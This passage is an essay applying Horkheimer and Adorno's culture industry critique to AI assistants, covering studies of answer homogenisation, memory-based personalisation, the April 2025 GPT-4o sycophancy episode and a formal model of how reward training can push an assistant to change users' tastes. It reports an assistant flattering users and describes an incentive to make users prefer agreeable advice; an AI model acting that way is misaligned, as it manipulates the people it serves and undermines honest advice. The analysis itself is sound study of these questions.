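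In the chapter, Horkheimer and Adorno compare the film star's personal touch, such as hair that curls over one eye, to Yale locks, which differ by fractions of a millimetre. They could have picked a better comparison, because that tiny difference stops a neighbour's key from opening the door. A small difference can matter, so a critic who calls one a sham has to say what it was supposed to do for people and show that it fails. Adorno tries this with jazz, but many people who know the music well think he misheard it, and what he took for decoration may be what they listen for. His questionnaire is the more useful idea, because one can ask who wrote the options, and whether a listener can add to them, without having any opinion about jazz.

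### Advertising, and customers who see through it

Horkheimer and Adorno accepted that advertising had once been useful. In a competitive market, it told buyers what was for sale and helped unknown firms with better methods find customers. They thought it now mostly protected big firms, since only those firms could afford it. They also thought culture had become hard to distinguish from advertising. A reader glancing at *Life* or *Fortune* could hardly tell the articles from the advertisements, and every close-up of a star advertised her name. American radio was free to listeners, so it could present a concert conducted by Arturo Toscanini as a "public service", although car and soap manufacturers paid for the station. These claims depend on their belief that the free market was coming to an end, so a critic who applies them to another period or business has to examine the finances there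 afresh.

In the chapter's last sentence, Horkheimer and Adorno write that consumers feel compelled to buy and use the industry's products "even though they see through them". Readers who remember them as calling the public dupes tend to forget this ending. A few pages earlier, Horkheimer and Adorno mention people who "have to" have seen *Mrs. Miniver*, a popular wartime film. A clerk may find it sentimental and buy a ticket anyway, because everyone in the office will be talking about it on Monday.

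This is hard to reconcile with the chapter's opening pages, where Horkheimer and Adorno write that control of the individual consciousness has already suppressed any need that might resist. If the clerk sees through the film, nobody has complete control of his mind. The two passages are consistent only under a less dramatic but more believable thesis, that the industry has more control over what people do, and over the alternatives they have, than over what they believe.

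### How the thesis differs from Marcuse's

A critic who uses Marcuse's definition has to prove both imposition and harm. To show that there is a circle, a critic has to show that earlier products helped form what people now expect, and that producers now cite this expectation as their reason for making more. Neither step requires a list of true needs. The baker's valley contains a circle, though everyone in it may be well fed and happy. Adorno wrote about needs directly in his "Theses on Need", but the argument for a circle doesn't depend on that text.

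The circle therefore proves less than Marcuse wanted, because it takes away a producer's favourite defence without showing that anything is wrong with the product. Horkheimer and Adorno certainly thought something was wrong. They say that the industry endlessly cheats its customers of what it endlessly promises, like a restaurant whose diners must make do with the menu. This gives them a standard of a sort, taken from the industry's own promises. A film that offers escape from drudgery but returns people to the same drudgery fails by that standard.

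Horkheimer and Adorno sometimes go beyond that limit. They also call amusement "the prolongation of work", because people seek it to recover their strength for the next day and because its mechanical rhythm resembles the factory's. "To be pleased means to say Yes", they write, meaning yes to society as it stands. This view is close to Marcuse's on relaxation, and it faces the same difficulty that the warehouse worker's holiday raised for him.

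### The charge of elitism

Bernstein reports in his introduction that defenders of postmodern culture see Adorno as an elitist who protected difficult modern art against a culture open to everyone. Some passages lend support to this view. The chapter calls the industry's products "rubbish" and suggests that if most cinemas and radio stations closed, the people who minded most would be the "slow-witted". In "Free Time", Adorno says that he has no hobbies and that calling his reading and music hobbies would make a mockery of them, although he admits that it is a privilege to enjoy one's work that much.

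One reply to the charge of elitism is that Horkheimer and Adorno also criticized serious art. They write that it gained its purity "with the exclusion of the lower classes" and that people who come home exhausted from a production line can't be blamed for wanting something lighter. They are also harsh about people who visit galleries for prestige, and about Toscanini. *Adorno on film and mass culture* (Andrae, 1979) distinguishes the Frankfurt critics from conservative enemies of mass culture because they attacked it from a radical position. Adorno answered the accusation of "arrogant esoterica" by distinguishing social importance from quality. He argued that if something touches millions of lives, that is a reason to examine it but not evidence that it is good.

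The last reply is a good one. The others show where Horkheimer and Adorno's sympathies lay, but they don't establish that anyone was entitled to call Donald Duck rubbish. The circle of manipulation and need that they describe doesn't depend on that judgment. A woman who adores Donald Duck can agree that the studio helped create the affection it now cites as its reason for making more cartoons.

### Active audiences and Adorno's second thoughts

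Stuart Hall, the Jamaican-born British cultural theorist, argued in his essay "Encoding/Decoding" that the makers of a programme cannot control what viewers take from it. For example, a worker who hears on the news that low pay rises are in the national interest may agree, agree in general but strike for his own rise, or conclude that "the national interest" means his employer's interest. *Reading the Romance* (1984), by the American scholar Janice Radway, studied a group of women who read many romance novels. Many of them used reading to claim some time for themselves from husbands and children, a purpose they brought to the books rather than took from the plots.

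This objection defeats the chapter's most extreme statement, that "the product prescribes every reaction", but it is weaker against the circle. Hall's worker may reject the whole outlook of the news and still have no say in the next bulletin. Radway's readers put the books to their own purposes, but they also bought them, and publishers count sales. Radway herself saw that reading might make it easier for a woman to live with a marriage that left her so little time. If so, a use that readers invented for themselves would still help to keep things as they were.

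Adorno partly agreed with the objectors. In 1963 he conceded that thorough research had not yet produced an "airtight case" that particular products make people regress. He relied instead on the proverb that steady drops hollow the stone, which assumes the effect it is meant to prove. In "Transparencies on Film", another essay in the collection, he warned that the models of behaviour a film officially recommends may not be the ones that affect its audience, and he wanted researchers to study this gap first. He thought the couples by then kissing openly in the streets of Prague and Rome had learned to do so from films that officially disapproved of loose living but showed plenty of it.

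"Free Time" describes a study that further changed Adorno's mind. The Frankfurt Institute investigated how Germans had reacted to the wedding of Princess Beatrix of the Netherlands and the German diplomat Claus von Amsberg, which television and the illustrated weeklies had covered incessantly. The researchers expected people to consider the event as important as the coverage suggested. Interviewers asked for immediate reactions, then asked control questions about the wedding's political significance. Many people who had watched eagerly judged its importance quite soberly. Adorno admitted that his expectations had been too simple and concluded that people accept what the industry gives them "with a kind of reservation".

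Adorno gives no proportions and says he had made only "a passing inspection" of the material, so we can't tell from the study how common such reservations were. The 1944 chapter already ends with people seeing through the products, but there it makes no difference to what they do. By 1969 he thought it offered "a chance of maturity" that might help to turn free time into freedom. The interviews recorded what people thought about a wedding but not what they did afterwards, so we can't use them to decide between the two views.

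### The Music Lab experiment

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, let the same songs compete in several separate markets, a kind of rerun that is impossible with the history of Hollywood. On a website called Music Lab, 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by obscure bands, rate them out of five stars and download the ones they wanted. Some participants chose without knowing what anyone else had done, while others could see how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group among copies of the market that developed separately, so a song could become a hit in one and fail in another. They also varied how prominently the site displayed the counts.

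The stronger the social influence was, the more popular the hits became relative to other songs, and the harder it was to predict which songs would be hits. Salganik and colleagues found that a song's quality, which they judged from the choices of people who couldn't see the counts, only partly determined its success. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up experiment with 12,207 participants, the researchers inverted the true popularity ranking. The false popularity became real over time for most songs, but not for the market as a whole, partly because the very best songs eventually recovered.

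These results support Adorno's account of plugging surprisingly well. He said that a song had to meet certain minimum requirements and that promotion could then make it a hit, which is roughly what happened to the songs between the best and the worst. A company that cited the download counts as proof that the public had simply preferred those songs would often have been wrong. But Adorno's account did not allow for songs good enough to regain popularity after a false ranking had placed them near the bottom. In the first experiment, no company promoted the songs. The participants influenced one another, so a popular song can become more popular without anyone manipulating the audience.

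A download also doesn't establish a taste, since people may download a song because others did and never play it again. The participants who chose alone had grown up with radio and records, so Horkheimer and Adorno would not have accepted their preferences as a measure of quality independent of the industry. Music Lab shows that popularity can influence people's choices while they are looking at a website, which is only part of the circle Horkheimer and Adorno described.

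## Whether assistants standardise what people write and choose

Visitors to Music Lab chose from a list of songs that somebody else had drawn up. Ruth isn't given a list when she opens her assistant, and nobody at the company chose garden centres as this evening's topic. To that extent, she is not in the radio listener's position.

But choosing a topic is different from choosing how it is treated. Suppose a man who lives near Ruth asks about opening a bakery, and both of them get a warm opening sentence, five points with headings, a caution near the end and an offer to draft a budget. Ruth's answer would suit him if bread replaced the bedding plants. This is Adorno's swapping test for hit songs, applied to advice. If assistants' answers are like this, the company has standardised the manner of reply, even though the customer chooses the subject.

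Dialogue still makes a difference, because Ruth can add her own option to Adorno's questionnaire. She can ask for the case against her lease, or have the assistant make that case as an imaginary bankrupt florist. So a critic who says that assistants standardise must mainly mean that people get similar answers when they don't ask for anything different. Most people probably don't ask, most of the time, but they do so out of habit, since the technology allows them to ask.

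### Arguments by analogy

Writers who apply the culture industry thesis to generative AI have relied heavily on analogy. *Is AI Art Another Industrial Revolution in the Making?* (2023) compares image generators with the machines that changed how people regarded craftsmen, and suggests that Horkheimer and Adorno might have seen AI pictures as more material for a mass culture that threatens high art. One of its examples is *Edmond de Belamy*, which the art collective Obvious made with a neural network in 2018, but a single picture can't show that pictures are growing more alike.

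*Un avenir commun au sein de la société numérique* (2025) finds the beginnings of an analysis of today's internet users in the 1944 chapter. These users rely on algorithms that also record what they do, which resembles the way the chapter's market researchers sorted people into income groups on coloured charts. But collecting data about two people doesn't make the answers they get any more or less alike.

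Berry thinks AI has changed the situation more deeply. Film and records copied something a person had made, whereas AI systems generate works that never had a human original, a process he calls "algorithmic genesis". He gives an estimate that bots may have accounted for up to a tenth of all music streams in 2021. This should interest critics of the culture industry because the bots fake public demand instead of influencing it. But bots have no tastes to standardise, so the figure is evidence of fraud, and we can learn little about human listeners from it.

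An analogy can suggest where to look for sameness, but someone has to compare many answers to find out whether it is there.

### How alike the answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared answers from more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail. They used 100 questions based on ones people had put to a chatbot, choosing those with many reasonable answers, such as a request for a motto or a metaphor, and collected 50 answers to each question from every model. Software then turned each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists, treated as directions in space. It is 1 when the directions coincide and close to 0 when the texts have little to do with each other. Random pairs of answers from the whole collection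 scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a question was above 0.8. That might only reflect each assistant's own style, but different models also gave similar answers, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, and they used several of the same phrases when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Two Qwen models gave a page about wealth and self-help the identical motto, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself", though this is less surprising because the same company makes both.

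Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, think these figures exaggerate the sameness. Two answers to the same question share a subject, a rough length and a chatty tone even when their ideas differ. So they measured the similarity of pairs that answered the same question with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. But pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so these shared features don't explain all of the sameness. Jiang and colleagues themselves say that their random pairs only indicate the scale and aren't a matched baseline.

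Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model note what each answer compared time to, which avoids embeddings. A river appeared in 80.5% of 750 metaphors from 15 models, and in 90.2% of 2,150 answers that Jiang's team had collected from 43 other models. I think this is more telling than any cosine similarity. But time was among the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer's team tried, and people have been comparing it to a river since Heraclitus. Without a matching set of human answers, we can't tell whether the models' answers are less varied than people's. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect some from paid online workers, but left the results out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

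Jiang and colleagues found a possible cause of the sameness when they asked 25 people to judge each of a set of answers. People often disagreed about which answer was better, and where they did, automatic judges matched individual ratings less well. These judges included reward models, which companies train to predict what people will prefer and then use to train assistants. If a company treats disagreement as noise around one right answer, its assistant may well drift towards whatever most people find acceptable. This could happen without anyone planning it, just as, on Adorno's account, hit songs first grew alike through imitation. Jiang and colleagues say they don't know why different companies' models resemble each other, but they mention shared training data and training on other models' output as possible causes.

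### What happens to people's own writing

Similar answers from AI assistants needn't produce similar writing, because people edit what they get and throw much of it away. Many studies can't measure the effect of this editing. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out that most of the research it reviews compares text written entirely by AI with text written entirely by people. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) reports that one such comparison, by Moon, Green and Kushlev (2024), found that essays by people added two to eight times as much to the variety of a collection as essays by GPT-4 did.

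In the best-known experiment on assisted writing, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers plot ideas from a language model. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), readers found these writers' stories more creative and enjoyable than those of people who wrote alone, but the stories were also more alike. The review calls this a social dilemma because each writer gains by using the ideas, but the public gets less variety.

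Horkheimer and Adorno thought the standardised product was also a bad one, whereas here each story is better and the writer has good reason to be pleased. A writer who gives the assistant five stars is right about her own story, but she can't see that forty other people have written something similar, so even an honest and discerning rating won't reflect the loss of variety.

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment in which 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and emailed a boss asking for two weeks' leave. Some wrote unaided, while the rest saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed and could accept them by pressing a key. The average similarity between Indian and American essays was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them.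 The suggestions shifted Indians' writing towards Americans' unaided style more than they shifted Americans' writing towards Indians', though both shifts were small.

The model's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi. Three Indians who had suggestions wrote about sushi, and none who wrote unaided did. The suggestions also changed essays on Indian subjects. One person writing unaided about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while another, with suggestions, ended on "happiness and warmth". Agarwal and colleagues trained a program to guess a writer's country, and it was right 90.6% of the time for unaided essays and 83.5% for those written with suggestions. On the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. A request for leave needn't mention any dish or festival, so the suggestions seem to have affected how people wrote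 as well as what they wrote about.

The size of the effect is less certain than the reported significance levels imply. The similarity tests treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent evidence, though only 118 people took part. Participants were also doing paid piecework with a minimum length, which gave them a good reason to accept suggestions. Users can't give instructions to this kind of autocomplete tool, so the experiment shows what happens without dialogue. Even so, the freedom to refuse suggestions limited the model's influence less than one might expect. Participants ignored or rejected almost nine in ten suggestions, but the model still supplied about half of the text in the Indian participants' essays.

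Some evidence suggests that AI assistance need not make writing more uniform. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment with 300 plots that a model had written in the roles of ten different characters. Writers who received these plots produced stories about as varied as those of people without AI, and perhaps more varied when they saw only one plot each. The paper concludes that the loss of variety may come from giving everyone the same set-up rather than from anything inherent in the technology. Horkheimer and Adorno similarly blamed the economics of film and radio more than the machines. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) criticises the field for testing a few fixed combinations of model, task and users, and for showing mainly that variety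 can shrink.

Sourati and colleagues studied a far larger sample of 880,000 texts. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reports that they found the core content stayed the same while the texts became more uniform and less complex. We would expect this if people kept control of their subjects and let the assistant shape the style. But Agarwal and colleagues' sushi example shows that the assistant sometimes influences the subject too.

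### How an assistant remembers its user

A company might avoid this standardisation by personalising the assistant for each user. A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless its makers add a way to do so. They can put a description of the user before each new question, have software search past conversations for relevant passages, or train a small add-on to the model for each person. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude now have some form of memory between conversations, according to *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026).

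*MemBubble* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how an assistant's memory usually works. Software saves what seems worth keeping from a user's conversations. When the user asks something new, the software retrieves the notes that seem relevant and adds them to the question before the model answers. If Ruth asks for a present for her sister, the software may retrieve a note that Ruth is opening a garden centre, and the assistant may suggest a fig tree where it would suggest a scarf to someone else.

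Tan and colleagues tested five such systems with six models. They took preferences that real people had expressed to chatbots and asked open questions about similar things in a different situation. The old preference was one natural answer among several. They collected ten answers each time and had a model group those that amounted to the same suggestion. They measured the variety of the ten answers by their entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of answers in each group. Entropy is 0 bits if all ten fall in one group and 1 bit if they split evenly between two.

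Memory reduced the entropy by about a third on average. With memory, all ten answers made essentially the same suggestion for about 34% of the questions, compared with about 6% without it. When the model got the user's entire history instead of selected notes, its answers were on average about as varied as they were without memory. Selecting the notes therefore seems to cause the narrowing, perhaps because a passing remark looks more important as one of five notes than as one line in fifty conversations.

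### Telling a real fit from a personal touch

*MemBubble* can't show whether personalisation is what Horkheimer and Adorno called pseudo-individuality, because a narrower range of answers for Ruth is compatible with a wide range across users. Suppose four people repeatedly ask their assistants for a novel. If they all get the same four novels in rotation, each of them sees plenty of variety, but their tastes make no difference. If each person always gets the same novel, and nobody else gets it, none of them sees any variety, but who is asking determines which novel is recommended. If all four always get *Middlemarch*, the assistants might still personalise the sales pitch, by telling a retired sailor that the book suits his love of long voyages and a nurse that she deserves a treat, even though the recommendation is the same for everyone.

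Information theory has a formula that separates these cases:

H(answer) = H(answer | user) + I(answer; user)

The total variety of the answers equals the average variety within each user's answers plus the information that the user's identity gives about the answer. With the rotation, the total is 2 bits, all of it within each user's answers. With a different novel for each person, the total is again 2 bits, but all of it comes from the user's identity. With *Middlemarch* for everyone, all three quantities are zero. Tan and colleagues measured the variety each user sees, H(answer | user). To test for pseudo-individuality, a researcher would have to measure I(answer; user), counting only the recommendation and not the tone. Even a high value wouldn't rule out pseudo-individuality, because an assistant could assign each person a novel at random and keep recommending it. The researcher would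 also have to swap the recommendations and see whether the sailor and the nurse were any worse off.

Nobody seems to have run this test on the assistants that people use. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026) comes close, comparing two ways of fitting a model to a person. For 50 short-fiction writers, training an add-on on each writer's work raised the probability the model gave to the actual next word, or piece of a word, by about 60% on average. Searching the writer's past work and adding passages to the prompt raised it by only about 6%. An assistant that relies on searching might therefore retrieve every clause of Ruth's lease and still write to her in the voice it uses for everybody, which would be the reverse of pseudo-individuality because the content would be personal and the tone standard.

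However, *APM* (2026), a study of how to test whether assistants adapt their style, warns that some may seem personal while still using a generic default. *OP-Bench* (2026) reports that memory made answers to related questions more alike and more affirming in tone. If Ruth's assistant works like this, it will keep mentioning the garden centre in approving terms.

*APM* also points out that changing the tone for each user doesn't directly change the information they get, so it raises less concern about people seeing only what suits them. Critics can call personalisation a sham if it changes only the tone, but everyone still gets the same facts about leases. If it changes the substance too, they can no longer call it a sham and have to worry about what Ruth is no longer told.

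Users don't seem to strongly prefer personalised answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes comparisons between answers that used stored memories about the user and answers that didn't. When researchers told the model to use the memories cautiously, people preferred the answer with memory 43.3% of the time. When researchers told it to personalise aggressively, that fell to 34.6%, and people preferred the answer without memory 49.3% of the time. In *MemUse* (2026), memory made almost no difference to satisfaction compared with a plain summary of earlier sessions, though only 29 people took part. Horkheimer and Adorno's remark that customers see through the products fits these results better than their remarks about control of consciousness.

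*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a larger trial at Google DeepMind, had 992 people talk to an assistant about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For some, the assistant kept nothing between sessions, while for others it had summaries of their earlier conversations or a profile based on a survey. Personalisation affected how people felt about seeking advice and how they shared information. But how competent and useful they found the assistant, and how close they felt to it, changed more through repeated use than through personalisation. Someone who feels that an assistant has got to know her may be right, but she might have felt much the same if it had kept nothing between sessions.

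### Asking for something else

The best case against the charge of standardisation is that anyone can ask for an unusual answer. Asking does help people get away from the most common answer, though perhaps not very far. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. That instruction more than tripled one measure of how widely the answers spread. Under the most effective rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a labelling model could classify. The effective number of different ideas, which gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from about 3.3 to 4, and that could be due to chance. Tan and colleagues similarly found that simple steps by users didn't undo the narrowing that memory caused.

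A reader can ask an assistant for Portuguese novelists that hardly anyone in England reads, even if she can't name one, and then ask what their critics disliked about them. A radio listener couldn't do that, and a bookshop with two shelves of translations would be little help. Experiments with a fixed task can't show whether people make such requests often enough to offset the assistant's tendency to give common answers.

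In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) defend AI material that people make in bulk with little effort, popularly called "slop" and despised by critics. They argue that people want more than human makers can supply, because many things that someone would enjoy have too small an audience to pay for their production. A film studio needs millions of viewers, whereas a father with an image generator can make a picture book for one child who likes both owls and cement mixers. Low production costs remove one cause of standardisation, but, as with Adorno's hit songs, they make variety possible without making it likely.

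Kommers and colleagues also appeal to history. In 1939 the critic Clement Greenberg dismissed both the songs of Tin Pan Alley, New York's songwriting trade, and Norman Rockwell's pictures as kitsch. People now call those songs the Great American Songbook, and Rockwell has a museum. Adorno analysed the same kind of songwriting, so the example also counts against his taste, though not against his description of the songs. They may be as alike as he said and still be worth singing, and the ones we remember are a small selection from a very large output.

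One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to judge pseudo-individuality from the product alone. Videos of people dancing in their underwear have long been easy to find, but AI can now make one that stars a member of the viewer's family. Horkheimer and Adorno would have seen the same dance with a different face, but for the dancer's sister, the face is what makes the video funny. Kommers and colleagues offer no measurements, and they leave the question of how the spread of slop will change the kind of content people want to later research.

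## How an assistant can change the tastes by which it is judged

The father who made a picture book about owls and cement mixers knew what his child liked before he opened the image generator, but by spring Ruth's assistant had helped form the taste it was satisfying.

### Four ways to end up with a satisfied user

Suppose Ruth starts out liking blunt advice, and an assistant serves that taste by giving her blunt advice. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) compares a personalised assistant to a bespoke suit, which fits its wearer better than one off the peg. The comparison works here because a tailor measures the customer's body without changing it.

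An assistant informs a user's taste when it tells her something about what she is choosing and she then chooses differently by the standard she already had. She may ask for short answers until she finds out that they leave out the penalties for ending a lease early. She then asks for long answers, but her aim is still to avoid expensive surprises. The woman whose waterproof coat leaked also learned something about what she had chosen and kept the same standard.

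An assistant changes a user's taste if she ranks the same answers differently even though she knows the same facts. For example, in January she would have preferred the reply that began with the lease, but in April she finds it sour.

An assistant can also leave Ruth's standard unchanged but remove the alternatives against which she formed it. She learned to like blunt advice from her brother-in-law, who gave it to her for years. If she stops calling him because the assistant is quicker, she may rate the assistant five out of five only because it is the bluntest adviser she still hears from.

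*The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) gives a reason to expect that this loss would eventually affect the taste too. They argue that people's preferences arise from their dealings with other people and things, so nobody has a finished set beforehand. An assistant that anticipates what someone will choose cuts out some of those dealings. They also discuss a proposal that assistants should act in line with users' expectations and avoid surprising them. An assistant that strictly followed this rule would be unlikely to send Ruth back to her brother-in-law. Their argument is conceptual, with no experiment reported, but researchers could test it.

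To tell the four apart, a researcher could ask people to rate the same anonymous answers before they start using an assistant and again some months later. If the assistant only served their tastes, the ratings should stay about the same. If it informed them, giving the same facts in a leaflet to people who never used the assistant should change their ratings by a similar amount. If Ruth had only lost her alternatives, a few evenings with her brother-in-law should bring her score for the assistant back down. A change in ratings that no new facts explain, and that persists when the old alternatives return, would be good evidence that tastes had changed. The researcher would still need a comparison group.

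### From a thumbs-up to the next model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company turns a language model into a new version of ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which it gives the model a prompt, scores the answers, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores combine several "reward signals", which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written rules for its models, and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much weight each signal gets, and therefore how far a pleasing manner can make up for a weak answer.

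OpenAI does not explain how it converts thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks into scores for new answers, but a common method is to use a reward model. When Ruth presses the thumbs-up button, her mark joins a large collection that may affect a later version of the assistant, but it doesn't retrain the one she is talking to. The later version goes to everybody, so Ruth and the bakery owner each help to train the assistant the other will use.

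Before a launch, OpenAI measures users' approval again. It gives the new version to a small number of people in an A/B test, which compares how two versions do with different users. It looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers they prefer side by side, and how they use the product. This is a reasonable check on many kinds of mistake. But a company that has trained a model to get more thumbs-up can't use a high count of them to judge whether that training was a good idea.

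### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks. Each change had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably made the shift towards sycophancy larger. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

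Before the launch, a few of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy as such. None of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. Its other tests looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' impressions, and later described this as "the wrong call".

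By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. In its first post that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. According to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

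The episode is good evidence that a company can make an assistant more sycophantic by rewarding it for approval, although OpenAI changed several things at once and can't say how much the thumbs ratings contributed. It is not evidence that the assistant changed anyone's taste, because most users had the new version for only a few days and OpenAI doesn't report measuring what they liked before or afterwards. The A/B test probably picked up a liking for agreement that people already had. User feedback was among the signals that alarmed OpenAI over the weekend, which suggests that some users soon tired of the agreement. Neither post gives figures for that feedback, so we can't tell whether the people who complained were the ones who had pressed thumbs-up.

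### A reward that depends on a changing taste

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models mathematically what happens when a system affects the tastes by which people judge it. It starts from a standard tool, the Markov decision process. A system in state s takes an action a, which leads with some probability to a new state s′ and earns a reward R(s, a, s′). Training looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total reward over some number of steps, called the horizon. The reward function R stays the same throughout.

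Carroll and colleagues replace R with a family of reward functions, R_θ. The symbol θ stands for a person's "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates things. The system's action now influences what θ will be next, as well as what state will come next:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability of arriving at state s′ and cognitive state θ′, given the current state, cognitive state and action. A person can rate the same advice 6 under one θ and 4 under another, and the system's earlier actions help determine which θ she has when she rates it.

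People's tastes also change without any system, so the researchers define influence by comparison with an inaction policy, under which the system does nothing. A policy π influences a person over H steps if

P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | inaction)

A system influences a user if the sequence of cognitive states she is likely to go through with it differs from the one she would be likely to go through without it. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best by that objective has this effect. Nobody needs to intend the influence, and the system doesn't have to deceive anyone.

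Influence is induced preference change when the part of θ that differs is what the person wants. The definition of influence covers both good and bad changes. A cookery school influences its students in this sense, and so does an assistant that corrects a mistake about leases, since beliefs are part of θ too. A critic therefore needs more than the formula to distinguish changing a taste from informing it. The comparison with inaction also raises a practical problem, which Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. Doing nothing could mean that Ruth's assistant had never existed, in which case she would still be phoning her brother-in-law, or that it suddenly stopped responding in April, after she had lost the habit of phoning him.

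### Ten sessions of advice

An example with invented numbers shows how the incentive arises. At first, a user like Ruth would rate a session 6 out of 10 if the advice is challenging and 5 if it is agreeable. Each agreeable session raises her rating of agreeable advice by 0.3 and lowers her rating of challenging advice by 0.2. Challenging sessions do not change her tastes.

If the assistant challenges her ten times, it gets ten 6s, or 60 points. If it agrees with her ten times, its ratings rise from 5 to 7.7 in steps of 0.3, for a total of 63.5. After n sessions, the total is 5n + 0.15n(n − 1) for agreeing and 6n for challenging. Agreeing has the lower total until the eighth session, when it reaches 48.4 against 48. So if a company trains the assistant to maximise total ratings over ten sessions, the best policy is to agree from the first session, even though she would have preferred a challenge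 in each of the first two. A mixture does no better. For example, one challenging session followed by nine agreeable ones earns 61.8.

A system that looks only one session ahead challenges her every time, because she rates challenging advice 6 and agreeable advice 5, so it never starts to change her taste. But it would not reverse a change that had already happened. Suppose she has three bad days in a row and asks for encouragement on each. After two agreeable sessions she would rate both kinds of advice 5.6, and after the third she would rate agreeable advice 5.9 and challenging advice 5.4. From then on the system would also agree with her, and each session would shift her taste further toward agreeable advice.

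Whether the ten agreeable sessions were good for her depends on which of her tastes we use to judge them:

| Taste used to judge the sessions | Ten agreeable sessions | Ten challenging sessions |
|---|---|---|
| The taste she has at each session | 63.5 | 60 |
| The taste she had at the start | 50 | 60 |
| The taste she has after ten agreeable sessions | 80 | 40 |

She lost 10 points by her first taste but gained 40 by her last, under which agreeable advice scores 8 and challenging advice 4. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" when no single policy is best by every taste the person could come to have. Adding up the ratings as they arrive rewards the assistant for changing her, so it isn't a neutral compromise. It also requires that a point mean the same to her in the tenth session as in the first.

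### Which taste should the company use?

A company could judge its assistant by the tastes people have when they first use it. In the example, this would keep the assistant challenging. Carroll and colleagues point out that it can also hold people to bad initial tastes. They imagine Charlie, who likes a therapy chatbot to encourage his unhealthy ways of thinking. A chatbot that maximised his initial taste would keep encouraging them, although he might soon have started to doubt them himself. This objective can also lead an assistant to change people's tastes. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that followed his original ambition would persuade him to become a poet and to remain one.

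Judging a system by people's final tastes gives it the most freedom to influence them, because their earlier tastes no longer count. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training assistants on human preferences is similar, since people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them. The training is also short-sighted, because people usually judge single answers rather than months of advice.

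Another possibility is to judge the assistant by the tastes people would have had without it. This resolves Charlie's case if he would have come to his senses anyway. But the assistant would then get no credit for helping him develop better tastes than he would have reached alone, as good teachers do.

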